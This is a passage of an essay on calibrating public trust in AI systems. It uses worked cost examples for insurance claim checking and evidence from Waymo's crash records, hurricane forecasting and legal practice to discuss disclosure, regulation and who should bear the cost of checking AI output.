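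Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI varies with the question. In spring 2025, 31% trusted it to regulate AI "responsibly" in the Ipsos survey, and 44% trusted it to do so "effectively" in a Pew Research Center survey. When Pew asked in February 2026 how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI effectively, 5% chose "a great deal" or "quite a bit", and another 20% chose "some".

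Defenders of the institutional view can reply that a regulator is easier to judge than the systems it approves. There may be one regulator for thousands of systems, and it will probably outlast any version of them. It can also collect results that no patient could. Most people don't have to examine its work themselves if journalists, courts and independent researchers do, and the public hears what they find. For example, after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because of heart risks, a US Senate hearing examined the FDA's handling of the drug.

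This reply is persuasive for people subject to AI, who can't investigate each system, but less so for users, because approval doesn't show them which answers to doubt. A medicine comes with a leaflet about doses and side effects, and users of an approved AI system would need something similar.

The reply also depends on somebody finding out when the regulator was wrong. People may never discover missed bleeds or wrongly refused benefits, so a lax AI regulator could keep a good reputation for years. Independent auditors could retest approved systems and publish how many they tested and how many failed. If they retested every approved program in the example, they would find 2 unsound ones among the careful regulator's 78 and 18 among the lax regulator's 94.

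## What calibrated public trust would change in deployment

Retests like these would show people how far to trust an approved system, and the benefit would come from what they do differently as a result. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI tool to settle 1,000 claims. The tool is right on 99% of the 900 routine claims and 80% of the 100 unusual ones, so it makes 9 errors on routine claims and 20 on unusual ones. Each error costs the company $1,000. Checking a claim costs $20 and catches any error.

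| What the company checks | Checks | Errors left | Total cost | Total cost if a check catches only half of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 29 | $29,000 | $29,000 |
| 100 claims picked at random | 100 | 26 | $28,100 | $29,550 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 0 | $20,000 | $34,500 |
| Only the unusual claims | 100 | 9 | $11,000 | $21,000 |

By the checking rule, a claim is worth checking if the tool has more than a 2% chance of being wrong about it. The tool's average error rate is 2.9%, so a company that knows only the average should check everything and pay $20,000. A company that knows where the tool fails pays $11,000. It lets 9 errors through, because catching them would take $18,000 of checks and save only $9,000.

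Checking at random achieves little, as in the earlier chatbot example. A hundred random checks save $900, while a hundred checks of unusual claims save $18,000. If checks catch only half of the errors, checking everything is worse than checking nothing, but checking the unusual claims still saves money.

But staff must be able to recognise unusual claims. If they spot only half, checking those brings the total to $20,000, the same as checking everything. If they spot fewer, they should go back to checking everything. "Less accurate on complex claims" is therefore a much less useful disclosure than "less accurate on claims that involve two insurers", even if both are true.

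### Adoption, refusal and release by task

Suppose three companies could use this tool. The first distrusts it and settles every claim by hand, without errors, at $40 each, for a total of $40,000. The second trusts it completely, checks nothing and pays $29,000. The third checks everything and pays $20,000. With calibrated trust, the first would start using AI, the second would check more, the third would check less, and each would pay $11,000. A government that judged a disclosure policy by how much AI use rose would see only the first company's improvement.

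Sometimes the only way to check an unusual claim is to settle it again by hand. The company can then keep the tool for routine claims, at a cost of $9,000 in errors, and have people settle the hundred unusual ones for $4,000, for a total of $13,000. If a regulator could only approve or ban the whole product, the total would be $29,000 with approval or $40,000 with a ban.

Some authorities already set rules for AI by task or place. New York's court system treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing but regards translation and transcription as less sensitive, according to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026). California permits driverless cars area by area. Until November 2025, Waymo's permit in Northern California covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

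This is harder with a chatbot, which people use for thousands of tasks that nobody has tested. Its maker could publish results for the most common and most dangerous tasks, but users would still have to guess how well it handles the rest based on how similar they are to the tested ones. The experiments on generalisation suggest that people may guess badly.

### How quickly a record ages

Good advice about which claims to check can become wrong when the tool is updated. Suppose the vendor's update raises accuracy on unusual claims to 99% but lowers it on routine ones to 97.5%. Average accuracy improves slightly, to about 97.7%. A company that still checks only the unusual claims now pays $24,500, when it could pay $19,000 by checking only the routine ones. The vendor could truthfully announce that the product is more accurate, even though the customers who had read the old disclosure most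 carefully would be checking the wrong claims.

How fast this happens depends on how fast models change. METR tracks a model's time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year.

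To turn that into an error rate, suppose a model completes half of the tasks as long as its horizon and 80% of tasks a fifth as long. One curve that fits both points is:

odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)^0.86

If a company publishes that its best coding agent fails on half of all four-hour tasks, the best agent a year later would fail on about 12% of them, at the rate of improvement METR has measured. Someone who remembered the published figure would expect about four times as many failures as the newer agent would produce.

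Estimates of the pace have also become outdated. METR previously estimated a doubling time of seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on its 2026 update. At that rate, the agent would still fail on about 26% of four-hour tasks after a year. The tests become outdated too. METR had to build new tasks because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By November, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the newer tasks.

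The hospital's scan program probably won't become outdated this fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and cautions that progress may be slower where answers are harder to verify. How long a disclosure stays accurate therefore depends on the task and on how often the vendor updates the product.

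A vendor can renew a record without repeating every test at the same scale. If the insurance tool gets 10 of 50 unusual test claims wrong, its true error rate is probably between 10% and 34%, and the company should check those claims even if the rate is at the low end of that range. Routine claims are much closer to the 2% line. With 2 errors in 200 tests, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%, so the company can't tell whether to check them. With 10 errors in 1,000, the range narrows to between 0.5% and 1.8%, which is entirely below the line. The vendor should therefore do most of its testing on routine claims, even though the tool is better at them.

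### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes an unusually complete record. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The company also releases the data so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

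An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, supports the general picture. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a person would typically report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The same comparison can't be made for Waymo's competitors, because companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

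On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

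Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May, and in June it recalled thousands of cars, some of which had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It updated the software and prepared to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). After the failures recurred, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). That recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and a second concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

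The 82% figure can be accurate and the freeway ban justified, because the figure covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. A passenger with calibrated trust would therefore keep taking the cars on surface streets but avoid them on freeways until better evidence came in, which is roughly what California's order requires. It would be a mistake to trust the cars on freeways because of the 82% figure, but a passenger who gave them up altogether after seeing the police video would lose a safer ride on surface streets.

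Even on surface streets, Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies widely by crash type and city. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The overall reduction ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that variation between cities comes from the human drivers, whose estimated rate was 2.49 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates were 0.86 and 0.67.

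The figures also combine many versions of the software, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the data would make each comparison less certain. Both points are right. As with the hospital's updated scan program, people have to judge a new version partly by how the company tests it. After the July fix failed, the DMV had less reason to accept Waymo's tests of the next fix.

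It is less obvious that the ban makes people safer. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles, and Waymo's cars have 0.3 when they meet no closures but also meet 200 closures per million miles and enter two of them. If one entry in ten injures somebody, the cars' total is 0.5, and the ban moves people into more dangerous human-driven cars. If half of the entries do, the total is 1.3, and the ban prevents injuries. We can't tell from Waymo's published crash figures which is closer to the truth, because they exclude freeways.

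The most useful new disclosure would be how many closures the cars had encountered and how many they had entered. Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. It could collect some of that evidence without risking passengers' lives on unproven software, because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

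### How safe people want the cars to be

People who know the crash rate still have to decide how low it should be. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people which levels of traffic risk they would accept. Their answers implied that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerated. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes on surface streets as its cars do, which would meet that standard. For police-reportable crashes, the rates from the IIHS study give a ratio of about 3.2, which falls short. The comparison is loose, because the survey and the two crash analyses measure risk differently.

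Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found similarly high safety demands for self-driving cars in three studies with 4,566 people (*How safe is safe enough?*). They trace these demands partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people believing they drive better than average. A driver who thinks she is twice as safe as average will see no benefit in a car that is 40% safer than average.

Some of those drivers are right, since the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. But this matters less than it may seem. Suppose impaired drivers account for 2% of miles and 20% of injury crashes. Everyone else then crashes about 18% less often than average, and a car with 82% fewer injury crashes than average still has 78% fewer than those drivers. The 78% figure would be more useful to a sober driver deciding whether to take a Waymo. Waymo says it can't reliably calculate the real figure,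 because nobody records how many miles impaired people drive.

Reimer thinks that as driverless cars spread, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". This fits the surveys as a prediction about what the public will accept, but if regulators made it a rule, people would go on dying in ordinary crashes while the cars improved. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

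Reimer also recommends that companies be open about the cars' limitations, including their use of remote staff, so that passengers can calibrate their trust. But he adds that "under-promising and over-delivering always wins", which is different advice. A company that under-promises wants people to expect less than they will get. Under-promising may help its reputation, but anyone who believes the company will undertrust the cars.

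### Storms and court filings

Calibration is much easier in hurricane forecasting. A forecast predicts where a storm will be at a stated time, and a few days later everyone knows whether it was right. The US National Hurricane Center compares its forecasts with the paths the storms took and publishes the errors. It has long used those errors to size the cone on its maps, which should contain the storm's centre about two-thirds of the time. The map therefore shows the public both the forecast and how large past errors have been, though people may still assume that places outside the cone are safe.

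When an AI model arrived, forecasters could score it on the same storms as their other tools. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts about as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and the center ranks it among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that it beat the center's official forecasts of storms' paths by up to 30% at five days, but only matched the official forecasts of their strength. Forecasters can therefore give the model more weight on where a storm will go than on how strong it will be.

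Lawyers have a duty to calibrate their trust in AI tools but little evidence to do it with. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association tells them to understand an AI tool's capabilities and limitations, and to verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. In New York, judges may adopt a model rule that requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to review it carefully and ensure that it contains no invented cases. Williams examined the New York courts' rules and guidance on AI and found that they repeatedly call for evidence that nobody has produced, such as error rates for particular legal tasks.

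In its place, institutions offer training, checklists and written policies. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed documents with invented material. The policy did not specify how much checking that tool needed on that task.

A lawyer can check in minutes whether a case cited by an AI tool exists. Precedents the tool missed are harder to find because nothing in the draft points to them. If the research would take six hours by hand, searching for missed precedents could take most of that time, and the tool would save almost none. A measured omission rate would help the lawyer far more than another reminder to be careful. She might reasonably accept the risk on a minor motion if the tool missed a controlling case in one search out of 500, but she should do the research herself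 if it missed one in 10.

Law can't copy weather forecasting completely, because lawyers may disagree about which precedents mattered, and a court's decision doesn't show whether the research was good. But Williams proposes shared test sets for each task, and software that would let a legal-aid office test a tool on its own documents without exposing clients' secrets. Under current guidance, each office is supposed to measure its own error rates. Each runs a small test in its own way, and the results don't form a record that others could use.

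### Knowing the record and still refusing

Some people expect calibrated trust to end most opposition to AI. Their argument is strongest where a system outperforms the people it replaces. If Waymo's comparison is right, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars did over the same distance, and the people hurt would not have consented to those crashes either. Anyone who wants to keep the cars off the road has to justify the additional injuries, and distrust isn't a justification if the record shows the cars deserve trust.

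A reliable system can still be unfair. Suppose an agency's clerks wrongly refuse 100 of 10,000 claims, spread evenly among applicants. A program cuts wrongful refusals to 50, but 40 of them go to a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants and used to receive only 10. Even if everyone knew these figures, the minority could reasonably reject the program.

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on consent. A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless car, but a road worker nearby doesn't choose to be exposed to it. A risk that is acceptable to the passenger may be unacceptable to the worker, who gets none of the convenience. Average crash rates don't separate the two groups.

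Greater reliability can give people a reason to refuse a system. Suppose a city's cameras misidentified half of the people at a protest. A critic could object that they were useless and would get bystanders into trouble. Perfect accuracy would remove that objection, but people who feared what the police might do with a list of protesters would have more to fear. Even if their trust in the cameras' accuracy were perfectly calibrated, they would oppose the cameras more with each improvement.

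People can also use principles to defend a mistaken belief about reliability, perhaps without realising it. Researchers could test for this by showing opponents of a deployment an accurate record of the system's failures, then asking whether they still object. Anyone who changed their mind would have been objecting, at least partly, to imagined errors. The others may have another reason or may not believe the record, so researchers would also need to ask what error rate they now expect.

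People with calibrated trust may still reject a system, but they will know what they are giving up. A town that votes against driverless cars after comparing their crash rate with that of human drivers is deciding based on its values, whereas a town that does so because of one video may have misjudged how safe the cars are.

### Who does the checking

Companies can use calibrated trust as an excuse to leave the checking to their users. A vendor that publishes its tool's weaknesses can say that customers knew the risks and should have checked. This is partly fair, because a lawyer, for example, knows her case and how much an error would hurt her client, and no vendor could review every draft for her.

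The vendor may still be able to remove the errors more cheaply than its customers can catch them. Suppose 10,000 insurance companies each use the tool from the first example on 1,000 claims a year. With perfectly calibrated trust, each pays $11,000 a year. If the vendor raised accuracy on unusual claims to 99%, checks would no longer be worthwhile, and each company would pay $10,000 a year for the remaining errors. The companies would save $10 million a year in total, so the improvement would be worth making if it cost $5 million. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, which in this example is the vendor, however good its disclosure.

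Customers with calibrated trust would solve part of this problem by paying up to $1,000 a year more for the better tool, so the vendor could recover its $5 million. Customers who couldn't tell the two versions apart would pay nothing extra, and the vendor would have less reason to improve the tool.

That pressure is weaker when the people who bear the errors don't choose the tool or can't check its work. People who represent themselves in court are an example. Williams points out that where a judge has adopted New York's model rule, they have the same duty as lawyers to review AI-assisted filings, without a lawyer's training. Many turn to AI because they have no other help. They can learn from a disclosure that a chatbot sometimes invents cases, but they may not know how to look a case up.

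Even paid professionals can take the blame for errors they had little chance of preventing. Madeleine Clare Elish's "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) describes how human operators absorb blame as a car's bumper absorbs an impact. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed her distraction, but also Uber's poor safety procedures and its failure to guard against operators becoming complacent. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

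That operator would have understood the car better if she had been told it could miss pedestrians, but she would still have had to watch an uneventful road for hours. A company that relies on people to catch its system's errors should therefore have to measure how many they catch under working conditions. If they catch too few, it should change the system or the job before it releases the product.
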